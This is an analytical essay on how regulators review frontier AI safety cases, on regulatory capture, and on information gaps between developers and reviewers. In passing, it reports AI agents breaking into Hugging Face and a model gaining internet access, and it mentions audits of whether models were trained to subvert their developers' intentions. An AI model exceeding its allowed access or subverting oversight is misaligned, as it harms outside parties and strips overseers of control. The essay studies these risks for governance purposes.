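# Representing the public in the regulation of frontier AI developers

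## Safety cases, regulators and the public

A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) counts only organisations that design and train a complete system, which excludes firms that build products on another company's model. Lawmakers use their own definitions, and OpenAI has a governance framework that covers both the frontier models defined in Californian law and the "general-purpose models with systemic risk" of the European Union's AI Act.

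Frontier AI systems can already help people carry out cyber-attacks, and later ones may help someone produce a biological weapon. When a regulator (a public body with legal powers over an industry) asks whether such a system is safe, the developer may answer with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough in a stated setting. Usually only the developer and the regulator take part in the review, so most of the people who would suffer if the argument were wrong have no say in it. One possible remedy is a public representative, a person or body with a formal role in regulation who speaks for people outside the firm and the regulator. Whether that makes sense depends partly on what kind of question a review has to settle. If "safe enough" were a purely technical finding, the public would need little more than good engineers at the regulator.

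### What a safety case contains

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, describe safety cases as defensible arguments that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". Safety cases developed in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where firms had traditionally shown that a design was safe by following specific design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics argued that these rules did not push firms to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. With a safety case, the firm must make the argument for safety itself, and reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the firm convinces them otherwise.

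Unlike other safety paperwork, a safety case concerns outcomes. A developer that ran the best available tests, or followed its own safety policy, still has to explain why doing so leaves the risk at an acceptable level. Most frontier developers have such a policy, known as a safety framework, which names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards each one requires. A developer that bases its safety case on a framework has to justify the framework too.

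Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into scope, objectives, arguments and evidence, and illustrate these parts with an imaginary system. The scope covers the system and the conditions of its use. In their example, the system is a network with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on web text using about 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Anyone with a free online account can use it, and an AI monitor flags suspected misuse to staff. As part of the scope, the developer also assumes up to a year of improvement in prompting and in the software around the model, and a limited amount of extra training. Once the system changes more than that, the developer must write a new case.

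The objective is that the system poses no unacceptable risk. In the sketch, a risk is unacceptable if the system has at least a one in ten million (10⁻⁷) chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people.

To show that the system meets this objective, the developer in the sketch uses an "inability argument", which claims that the system could not cause harm on that scale even if it tried. The developer breaks this argument down into red lines, which are capabilities the system must not have, and argues that the system has crossed none of them, stating how confident it is in each claim. For a more capable system this argument would fail, and the developer would have to show that its safeguards work or that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities to cause a catastrophe.

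The evidence consists of reports: a survey of possible risks, the consultation in which named experts set the red lines, test results and the code that produced them, the findings of outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its flaws), and a forecast of how far later enhancements could raise the system's capabilities.

Buhl and colleagues do not claim that a safety case of this kind would be sound, even for near-future systems. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry. Most practitioners think they do, but critics reply that an adequate case is so hard to write and review that the exercise can produce false assurance.

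### Who writes, reviews and decides

A safety case passes through three stages. The developer produces it, since the developer has the most information about the system and the most resources. A separate team inside the company, an outside auditor or a regulator then reviews it. Finally, the company's leadership, its board or the regulator decides whether to go ahead. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, the regulator reviews the case and must approve it before granting a licence to build or operate. A government could choose something weaker for AI. It could require developers to submit safety cases without taking the power to stop a release, or a regulator could use the case after an accident to judge whether the developer had been negligent.

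The largest frontier developers have largely kept review and decisions internal. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, which describes the position in 2025, Google DeepMind sends its response plan to its own councils when a model reaches an alert threshold, and Anthropic escalates high-risk cases to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects some of the company's directors. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company's internal reviewers advise its leadership, which makes the final decision.

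OpenAI went further in September 2026, shortly after pausing the training of its most capable models because one of them had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. On 28 September it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which states that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well.) The statement does not specify who would require the documentation. Ideally, the documentation would become a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

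The guidelines that came with the statement describe an internal company process. A member of another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. 卜淑情 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that internal oversight bodies can see the document and that auditors are to get enough access to check it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply to reinforcement learning, not to deploying a finished model. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the guidelines but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

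OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reported that by November OpenAI said it now required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. A week later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. An internal advisory group may review the results, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

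At the end of that month Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, proposed common standards for the industry in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) pointed out that the proposal does not specify how the thresholds would be enforced or what role governments would play. OpenAI has therefore adopted much of the form of a safety case, but its own managers still have the power to approve one.

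### Where value judgements enter

Buhl and colleagues treat "safe enough" and "does not pose unacceptable risk" as the same thing. Engineers can measure what a system does under test, but not whether its risks are acceptable, because that depends on who is accepting them and for what purpose.

A system with a yearly chance of 10⁻⁷ of killing 1,000 people is exactly at the sketch's limit, and so is a system with the same chance of killing a million, although its expected toll is a thousand times higher (0.1 deaths a year against 0.0001). A system that killed several hundred people every year in scattered accidents would also satisfy the objective. The limit covers only deaths, yet Buhl and colleagues also count hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or serious disruption of the political order, as catastrophic. These are not mistakes, since they offer the sketch only as an illustration.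 But any developer that writes a real limit will have to choose which harms to count and how to weigh a small chance of an enormous disaster against a larger chance of a lesser one, and test results cannot settle those choices.

The limit also does not depend on who might die. A developer's shareholders and customers gain from a release, while the harm may fall on people who are neither. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a separate company that hosts AI models, and the incident set off an argument about what outsiders should have to tolerate. In comments reproduced on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, Sean Heelan took OpenAI's position to be that training must go ahead while the company tries to keep incidents few. He thought a developer should not train until it can guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses. Mowshowitz would accept some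 expected interference if the damage stayed well within what OpenAI could pay and OpenAI did pay. The two could disagree about whether a training run should start even if they agreed on every probability.

The argument itself may also be wrong. Experience alone could not establish the sketch's limit, because even with no disasters on record, 95 per cent confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁷ a year would take about 30 million years of operation. The figure must therefore rest on the argument. Suppose a reviewer sees a 1 per cent chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and believes that with such a flaw the yearly chance of disaster would be one in a thousand. The overall risk is then at least 0.01 × 0.001, or 10⁻⁵ a year, a hundred times the limit. To get back under the limit, the reviewer would need to put the chance of a flaw below one in 10,000, which is hard to justify for a method that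 Buhl and colleagues call early-stage. In practice the reviewer has to accept some doubt, and how much depends on how bad it would be to approve a dangerous system and how bad it would be to hold back a safe and useful one.

A legislature could help with the choice of harms and the level of risk by fixing the limit in advance and leaving reviewers only to measure against it. This would help much less with doubt, which arises anew in each case, or with the red lines, which in the sketch come from a panel of experts deciding how much capability is too much. Large parts of a review are still technical. Whether a model can complete a given cyber-attack is a factual question, and a representative of the public has no special insight into it. But a reviewer who knew the answers to all such questions would still have to decide whether other people should run the remaining risk.

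### The public interest and who speaks for it

The usual view is that the regulator should decide in the public interest. In its plainest sense, this means what is good for people as members of the public, leaving aside any stake they have as a company's owners or employees. There is little agreement beyond that. On one view, the public interest is the sum of everyone's gains and losses, so a large benefit to many can outweigh a grave risk to a few. On another, it covers only interests that everybody shares, such as not dying in an engineered epidemic. A third view leaves the content undefined and treats the outcome of a fair procedure as the public interest, so who takes part becomes central.

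People also disagree about what the public interest requires of AI companies. Altman and Brockman consider it imperative to keep building smarter AI, citing scientific discovery, treatments for disease and national security. In September 2026 James Uthmeier, the attorney general of Florida, asked a court for an emergency order halting the development of ChatGPT until third parties had approved its guardrails, and said he was protecting Florida families. Both sides claim to have ordinary people in mind. A public representative cannot resolve this disagreement, and anyone who claims to speak for "the public" without saying which people were consulted, or how they were chosen, deserves some suspicion. OpenAI's own leaders hold that society should decide how far machines should surpass human intelligence, but that leaves open the hard question of how society should make the decision.

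An auditor is an outside examiner who checks a developer's evidence or conduct and, unlike a public representative, represents no group. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four auditors in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, is to place six people inside the company for four months to examine four claims, including that training gave models no incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI agreed the scope with each auditor and may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed objected that such terms make it easy for the company to keep things hidden. Better access would answer that objection and improve the audit, but it would not give Apollo standing to say how much risk the residents of Florida,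 or anywhere else, ought to accept.

A government official is harder to tell apart from a public representative, because the official's job is also to act for the public. But a regulator can approve or refuse, answers to ministers or a legislature, and has to weigh safety against other aims its government has set, which may include economic growth and national security. A public representative, in the sense relevant here, puts the case of people who are not present to those making the decision and objects when the reasoning neglects them, but does not take part in deciding.

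The argument for a public representative depends on how regulators behave when they review a safety case, where they have wide discretion and know less than the developer. If they always weighed the public's interests properly, a representative would duplicate their work at extra cost. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk systems but warn that such a subjective review may leave more room for regulators to favour the company unduly.

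## How regulators come to favour the firms they review

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry's influence leads its regulator to serve the industry at the public's expense. An official can favour a firm without taking a bribe and while believing that the decision is right. The firm may have more at stake than anyone else, officials may expect to work for it later, the two sides may come to think alike, or the regulator may depend on the firm to understand the product. These causes can all be present at once, but each would look different in the review of a safety case.

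### Unequal stakes

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups with a lot to gain organise more easily than large groups whose members each have little to lose. Suppose approval of a new model is worth $500 million to its developer and imposes an expected loss of $10 on each of 100 million people. The public's expected loss is twice the developer's gain. But hardly anyone would read a long technical document to save $10, whereas the developer could sensibly spend millions of dollars to get its safety case approved. Engstrom (2013) treats these unequal stakes as part of the classic account of regulatory capture.

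George Stigler, another economist, turned this kind of reasoning into a general theory of regulation in 1971. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts, he thought that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. In his theory, established firms want strict rules because these keep competitors out. But a developer with a safety case under review usually wants a reviewer who will accept weaker evidence. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), Carpenter and Moss use "corrosive" for capture that is not anticompetitive.

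During the review, the developer's engineers and lawyers would answer every question and contest every unfavourable finding, while nobody would write in on behalf of the people who would bear the risk. The reviewer would also have a stronger incentive to approve than to refuse. A refusal brings an immediate complaint from the company, and perhaps from a minister who wants the investment, while a mistaken approval usually has no visible consequence because the disaster it makes possible is rare.

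### Careers

Frontier developers would often like to hire the people best able to judge a frontier safety case. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives in AI regulation, points out that when regulators and developers share a pool of staff, this can lead to group-think about the risks. Companies may also find ways to reward officials for approving their systems, and if being first to market is valuable enough, those rewards may outweigh anything the government can offer.

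*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell et al., 2024) describes the case of Cédric O, a former senior French official known as a critic of the technology industry. After co-founding the AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it from requirements in the European Union's AI Act. A safety-case reviewer might be influenced less visibly, even if no one offers them a job. Someone who hopes to join a developer next year could record a serious objection as a minor comment, and someone who has just left one could be assessing a test that former colleagues designed.

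The prospect of a job could also make a reviewer tougher, since a company may prefer to hire the official who found the most flaws. Reviewers who used to work for a company also know where the evidence is likely to be weak. Observers can therefore learn little from a career move unless they know what the official decided before it.

### Shared outlook and status

Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, tried to explain why American financial regulators made so many decisions that suited banks in the years before the crisis of 2007–2009. One of his examples is a lawsuit that Barbara Smiley, a Californian, brought against Citibank in 1992 over late fees on her credit card. During the case, the federal regulator of national banks proposed a rule that classed late fees as interest, so that only the law of South Dakota, where Citibank had put its card subsidiary, applied to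 them. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won.

Kwak does not conclude that Citibank had captured the regulator, because one could plausibly argue that freeing banks from fifty sets of fee rules would make credit cheaper. He suggests that regulators are open to influences that have little to do with self-interest or argument. According to ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, he found that they more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people of high status, and people in their personal networks.

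A reviewer of AI safety cases may have gone to the same conferences as the developer's safety team and may share its belief that careful companies should stay ahead of careless ones. Such a reviewer might read a gap in the evidence charitably, assuming that serious people must have checked, but be less receptive to a residents' group that makes a sound objection in unfamiliar language. This bias is hard to prove, because a reviewer who trusts a developer out of fellow feeling could write the same report as one who has examined the evidence and agrees with it. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, admitted that the hard part had been distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

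### Dependence on expertise

Some reviewers want to be sceptical but lack the means. If a developer reports that a model scored below a red line, the reviewer needs to know whether the test showed everything the model could do, but the people with the most experience of that model work for the developer. After several reviews, the regulator may come to see the developer's testing methods as what a normal safety case contains. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole built an economic model of capture based on firms knowing things that others do not. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner showed how firms can instead overwhelm an agency with information.

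Thomas Metcalf argues in *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) that AI regulation is especially prone to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* lists his reasons as rapid innovation, the industry's information advantage over regulators, and the concentration of resources. All three make regulators more dependent on the firms they review, since a reviewer's knowledge goes out of date quickly and few organisations outside the industry can afford to replace it. These factors make capture more likely, but they are not evidence that it has happened.

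### Fixed rules compared with safety cases

A regulator could avoid much of this personal judgement by writing fixed rules, such as a list of tests that every developer must run. Buhl and colleagues leave open whether a regulator is easier to capture when it writes fixed rules or when it reviews safety cases. They think industry may find it easier to lobby a rulemaking process than the review of a safety case, but that a subjective review leaves more room for favours. A regulator that never has to specify good safety practice may also rely more on industry for information about it and build less expertise of its own.

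Outsiders can also see less of what happens in a review. Rules are usually public and fairly short, and it is often clear whether a firm has followed them, but safety cases may be long, technical and partly secret. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could compensate by publishing guidance on how they review cases, explaining individual decisions or submitting to audits.

In 2003 the federal bank regulator from Smiley's case proposed to override more state laws. It received over 2,700 comment letters, and Kwak reports that most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan. The regulator kept the core of the plan anyway, but the letters let outsiders see whom it had overruled. With safety cases, a regulator could favour a developer through dozens of private judgements about whether a particular test was good enough, each too minor to attract public comment.

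The conditions under which Buhl and colleagues favour safety cases for frontier AI also make capture more likely. They favour them when developers know much more than regulators, because the burden of finding good safety practices then falls on those best placed to find them, but this gap in knowledge also makes the regulator more dependent on developers. Buhl and colleagues also favour safety cases when there are few developers, because reviews can be prompt and thorough, but the same few people will then meet repeatedly.

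### What researchers have found in AI policy

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts worked in government, universities and civil society, mostly in the United States, and none belonged to a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add to it and asked which mattered most. Two of the researchers coded the transcripts independently, and the other two settled disagreements.

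| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steer which problems and remedies policymakers consider | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shape research through funding, jobs and computing power | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold information or release it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Use the prestige of executives and engineers | 7 |
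| Media capture | Influence coverage, for example by paying for content | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Fund candidates or offer favours | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delay official processes | 1 |
| Information overload | Submit more material than officials can assess | 1 |

Some interviewees thought career moves were not yet a major problem, while others expected them to increase once regulations were in force. Most did not believe that industry had already captured American AI policy.

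The counts show which channels informed observers notice, but not how often companies use each one or whether it changes any decision, so they are not evidence that agenda-setting is 15 times as powerful as procedural obstruction. Leaving out company employees probably reduced self-serving answers, but it also excluded the people who know what the companies intended. The interviews were about policymaking, at a time when no regulator in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union was enforcing rules on general-purpose AI. Selective disclosure and prestige could easily affect the review of a single model too, but campaign donations are less directly connected to it.

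In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues tried to count instances of influence in the news. They listed 27 mechanisms in five categories, including lobbying, retaliation against whistleblowers and disregard of existing laws, and looked for them in 100 articles. They picked 25 of the articles at random from a collection they had built up in their own discussions. The other 75 were Reuters reports published around three international AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act.

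Two researchers coded each article separately. They recorded exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, at least one shared mechanism for another 44, and none in common for 35. They then discussed the differences and discarded labels they could not agree on. The final count was 249 instances, with 79 in the first set of articles and 170 in the Reuters set. Eleven Reuters articles contained none.

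The results depended heavily on the choice of articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the researchers' own collection but only 3 per cent of the Reuters reports, and moves between government and industry appeared in 24 and 5 per cent respectively. The list is also so broad that a company breaking copyright law can count as an instance, even if no regulator did it a favour. Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure the extent of capture or its causes, yet they urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency. The 249 coded instances alone cannot justify that. The study is more useful as a catalogue of behaviour to look out for.

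### Can safety advocates help established firms?

Pressure for stricter regulation can lead to capture too. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, bases this argument on the economist Bruce Yandle's "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory. The name comes from bans on Sunday alcohol sales, which Baptists supported on moral grounds and bootleggers supported because they removed legal competition. R Street compares AI safety advocates to the Baptists and accepts that many of them are sincere. But it argues that their warnings make strict regulation respectable, and that established developers can then shape the rules so that the costs fall hardest on smaller rivals.

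A requirement to produce elaborate safety cases could favour large developers, which already employ people who can write them, over new competitors that may not. One of the experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues suggested that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, so that others have to match it. In September 2026, OpenAI called for compulsory safety documentation and included its own guidelines. The call is equally consistent with that motive and with real alarm at what its models had just done.

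There is little evidence that AI developers want regulation as a barrier to competitors. Only three of the 17 interviews touched on the idea, and one of those experts thought it "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most interviewees worried more about weak rules or none at all. Buhl and colleagues expect a safety-case requirement for frontier systems to cover only a few well-resourced companies. The R Street Institute points out that competition is fierce, with the lead passing between five or six companies and about ten more close behind. The leaders therefore have a reason to seek protection, though this isn't evidence that they have done so.

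As an alternative, R Street proposes competing private bodies that would set standards and lose customers if their assurances proved worthless. *Regulatory Markets* (2023) also proposes a role for private regulators but warns that they may help the AI companies that buy their services cheat on the government's goals. *Both eyes open* is more optimistic about a market with many private regulators, though its model does not include capture.

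Groups outside the AI industry might also try to use a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that AI threatens the livelihoods of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers and media companies. A public representative could end up speaking for one of these groups in the name of everybody.

### Proving capture

Carpenter and Moss argue that people diagnose capture far too readily. In a well-known letter of 1892, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the commission that regulated railways, because he expected it to adopt the railways' point of view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss point out that the letter shows only that one interested observer predicted capture, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof that capture happened.

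They ask anyone who alleges capture to meet three requirements:

- State what the public interest is, precisely enough that someone else could show the statement to be wrong.
- Show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- Show that the industry acted with the intention of bringing this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

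An industry's gain from a policy is not enough to show capture, because every policy makes somebody better off. One bad approval is not enough either, because Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens consistently or repeatedly.

They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public still gains overall. A regulator that made developers fix most serious flaws but let a few through as favours would be weakly captured, and abolishing it would make matters worse. Most of the agencies their book examines were nearer to weak capture than to strong.

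The public interest is the hardest requirement to meet. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, an article on how people use the term, reports that researchers have not found an objective way to identify capture because the usual definitions depend on value judgements. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested deriving the public interest from the laws a legislature has passed. That would help if a law set a numerical limit on risk, but if it only required a model to be "acceptably safe", observers would still have to make a value judgement.

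The requirement of intent creates a different problem, because a reviewer can come to admire a developer's scientists without anyone at the developer planning it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases, and cultural capture is likely to be prominent among them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do some of its certification work. In 2009, Boeing joined a programme under which it selected and managed the employees who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, after faulty readings from a single sensor led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The crashes killed 346 people.

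The public interest is unusually clear in this case. Federal law requires the FAA to promote safe flight, and under the agency's rules a failure that could destroy an airliner must be extremely improbable. A design in which one bad sensor could set off a fatal dive is hard to reconcile with those requirements.

There is also evidence that the FAA shifted towards Boeing in at least some decisions. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that FAA managers had sometimes overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The case against delegation as a whole is weaker. The FAA had too few engineers to check everything, Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better, and American airlines had very few fatal accidents in the decade after 2009. A reasonable official could have thought that delegation served the public, just as one could have defended the rule on late fees.

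As for action and intent, Boeing lobbied for a 2018 law that expanded delegation, but Congress passed it more than a year after the FAA had certified the MAX, so the law cannot explain the approval. In a 2021 settlement with federal prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived FAA officials about MCAS. Those officials were responsible for pilot training, so the admission establishes an intention to influence the decision on training. But officials who approve something because a company has misled them are not favouring the company, and may be entirely impartial.

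By Carpenter and Moss's standard, there is a fair case that some of the FAA's decisions show capture, but it remains unproved that the delegation programme does. The same question could arise if an understaffed AI regulator let a developer's internal reviewers sign off parts of a safety case. Observers would then have to work out whether they were seeing a sensible division of labour, a favour to the developer, or deception.

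### Signs an observer could check

Observers of safety-case reviews can look for signs that a regulator favours developers before a disaster happens. If the regulator publishes what it will count as adequate evidence before the first case arrives, they can compare later decisions with that baseline. They could check whether it accepts less testing or a smaller safety margin for a new model than it did for an earlier one with similar capabilities, and whether it gives a technical reason. Suppose the regulator changes its criteria 20 times, and 18 of the changes make them easier for developers to meet. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least 18 favouring developers would be about 1 in 5,000. Chance would therefore be an unlikely explanation, but the regulator might have relaxed its criteria because it understood the models better.

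A high approval rate is weaker evidence that a regulator favours developers, because developers may withdraw poor cases or fix them in early talks with the regulator. The number of claims a developer dropped or rewrote after questioning would be more informative, as would whether any condition of approval delayed the developer or cost it money.

An observer could look for signs of industry action by comparing the dates of meetings and job moves with the dates of decisions. It would also be worth examining passages in the regulator's reasons that repeat the developer's wording, and any case in which managers overruled their technical staff soon after the developer complained. Dependence on the developer's expertise is easier to measure, by counting how many of the tests on which an approval relies were designed or run by someone else.

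The regulator could check for cultural capture by having a second team, which has never dealt with the developers, review a sample of old cases. If this team is consistently stricter, familiarity may have made the first reviewers more lenient, although those reviewers may also have learned something relevant from talking to the developers that was missing from the documents. Most of these checks require papers that normally only the developer and the regulator hold.

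## What developers know and regulators do not

A regulator reviewing a safety case starts from documents the developer wrote. The developer also knows much that is not in them, such as which experiments its staff abandoned and how the model behaved during months of internal use. This gap between what a developer and its reviewers know about a system, called information asymmetry, can concern facts, conduct or skill.

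Hidden facts are about what the system can do. A developer might know that its model produces working malware about once in 200 attempts, while the regulator has seen only ten attempts, all of them failures. Hidden conduct is about the developer's own actions, such as how hard its testers tried, whether the training data contained the test questions, and whether anybody reads the misuse alerts at weekends. Economists call it adverse selection when hidden facts distort a decision, and moral hazard when hidden conduct does.

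Developers and regulators may also differ in skill. Reading the same log file, a developer's engineer might see that a run of failures came from crashed test software, while an official might conclude that the model could not do the task. Letting officials test the model helps uncover hidden facts, and letting them read internal records and question staff helps uncover hidden conduct. Neither helps much if the regulator cannot hire people who understand what they find.

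### Why silence should count against a developer

In theory, a regulator could learn what developers know without inspecting anything. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that sellers may have to reveal everything they know if buyers assume the worst about anything left out. *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* recounts that this result was a surprise because George Akerlof had argued in 1970 that hidden differences in quality could severely damage a market.

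The same reasoning applies to safety. Suppose that models come in five equally common levels of danger, from 1 (safest) to 5, and that a developer can prove its model's level at no cost but cannot forge the proof. If no developer disclosed its level, the regulator would assume the average, level 3, so developers at levels 1 and 2 would do better by disclosing theirs. The average of the remaining models would then be 4, so developers at level 3 would disclose too. That would raise the average to 4.5 and give developers at level 4 a reason to disclose. Only developers at level 5 would stay silent, and the regulator could infer that any undisclosed model was at that level. Economists call this process "unravelling".

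The argument requires disclosures to be truthful, and Grossman and Milgrom assumed that laws against fraud were strong enough to ensure this. Regulators can use such laws more easily against a false test score than against a true score from a half-hearted test. Many claims in a safety case are also forecasts, such as how much better a model will perform after users have experimented with it for a year, and nobody can verify those during the review.

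Regulators can treat a developer's silence as a sign of danger only if disclosure has no other drawbacks. Fully proving that a frontier model is safe might reveal trade secrets or help attackers, so a developer could stay silent either because its model is dangerous or because it has a valuable secret to protect.

Finally, the developer must have the information, and the regulator must know that it does. Suppose half the developers in the example never ran the tests. Those that ran them and found their models at level 4 or 5 could then keep quiet and pass for untested. The regulator could not tell the two groups apart, so it would estimate the average level of the silent developers' models at about 3.4, a better result for the developers hiding a 4 or 5 than disclosing it. A developer that fears bad results would also have a reason not to run the tests.

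Even if all these conditions held, the regulator would have to notice that evidence was missing, which is difficult when the evidence concerns a capability it has never heard of. It would also have to act on its suspicions, and refusing approval brings immediate complaints. Companies in other industries have not behaved as though unravelling were inevitable. In 1998, for instance, the National Restaurant Association opposed a requirement that restaurants in Los Angeles County display their hygiene grades.

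### Choosing which tests to report

A developer that chooses which results to report can mislead a regulator without making a false statement. An unsafe system might have an even chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests. If the regulator names four of the tests in advance, the system passes all four with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25 per cent.

If the developer instead runs all ten and reports any four, it can show four passes whenever the system passes at least four. Of the 1,024 equally likely patterns of passes and failures, 176 contain three passes or fewer, so the developer can show four passes in the other 848, or 82.8 per cent of the time.

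How much a regulator should learn from four passes depends on how a safe system would have done. Suppose a safe system passes each test 95 per cent of the time, and the regulator initially thinks the system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Four passes on tests fixed in advance should raise its confidence that the system is safe to about 93 per cent. Four passes that the developer picked should raise it only to about 55 per cent, because nearly every system, safe or not, could have produced them.

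Seeing all ten results would be better still. If the regulator required at least nine passes, it would approve an unsafe system about 1 per cent of the time and a safe one about 91 per cent of the time.

Real tests of one model are rarely independent, since a single weakness may show up in several of them. If the ten tests always agreed, an unsafe system would have an even chance of showing four passes whether or not the developer chose which results to show. But developers usually run many kinds of tests, with different prompts, tools and versions of the model, which leaves them plenty of room to choose. A regulator can limit that choice by fixing the tests beforehand or by requiring a record of every test the developer ran. If the tests are fixed, though, developers can train a model to pass them.

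### When the regulator keeps the evidence to itself

A regulator may not pass on the evidence it obtains. *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1991) analyses a firm, an agency that supervises it and a legislature that sets the terms. The firm knows its costs, but the legislature does not. The agency sometimes finds proof of those costs. It can then report the proof or claim to have found nothing, but it cannot fabricate proof.

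A firm with low costs earns more while the legislature thinks its costs may be high, so it would offer the agency something to keep quiet about them. This could be a bribe, a future job or an easy working relationship. The legislature can reward the agency for producing evidence of the firm's costs. It can also let the firm keep a smaller share of any money it saves, so that the firm gains less from concealment. This gives the firm less reason to be efficient, which the legislature accepts in exchange for more honest supervision.

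Laffont and Tirole concluded that an interest group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance. An agency that can hide evidence but not invent it can sell a favour to groups that want the evidence hidden, but not to groups that want it published, because an honest agency would publish it anyway. In the working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, they therefore rejected the idea that whichever group will pay most captures the regulator.

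In a safety-case review, an official might find that a crucial test understates what the model can do and still report to the minister that there were no major concerns. A legislature could reduce the temptation to hide such findings by splitting approval into stages, so that no single finding determines whether a whole product is approved. The theory concerns prices and costs, though, and assumes that the agency is the only outsider who can find the evidence. An official who kept quiet would be taking a risk if someone else might find the same flaw.

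### One neutral inquirer or two advocates

Two opposed advocates may gather more evidence than one impartial investigator, though adding a second investigator costs money. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained why in *Advocates*. They considered a decision-maker who cannot observe how hard an investigator works and can pay only according to the resulting decision.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator is deciding whether to loosen the conditions on a model's use, tighten them or leave them alone. A search for reasons to loosen them has a 40 per cent chance of success, and a search for reasons to tighten them has the same chance, independently of the first. If both succeed, the evidence cancels out and the conditions stay as they are.

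Suppose the regulator hires one neutral inquirer and pays a bonus if the conditions change. An inquirer who searches on only one side earns the bonus 40 per cent of the time. Searching on both sides raises this to 48 per cent (2 × 0.4 × 0.6), because evidence on one side can cancel evidence on the other. The extra 8 percentage points may not justify the second search. Paying the bonus when nothing changes would be worse, since the inquirer could earn it by doing nothing.

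If two advocates are each paid only when their own side wins, searching raises an advocate's chance of payment from zero to 24 per cent (0.4 × 0.6), even when the opponent searches too. That is three times the neutral inquirer's gain from the second search, so a bonus a third as large is enough. Each advocate will hide whatever hurts their own side, but the other has a strong incentive to look for it.

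Dewatripont and Tirole's result depends on how the decision-maker sets rewards. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017) point out in *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* that the model lets the decision-maker commit in advance to rewards based on the outcome. Regulators seldom do this. The developer already has such a reward, because approval lets it sell the product, but nobody on the other side has a comparable one.

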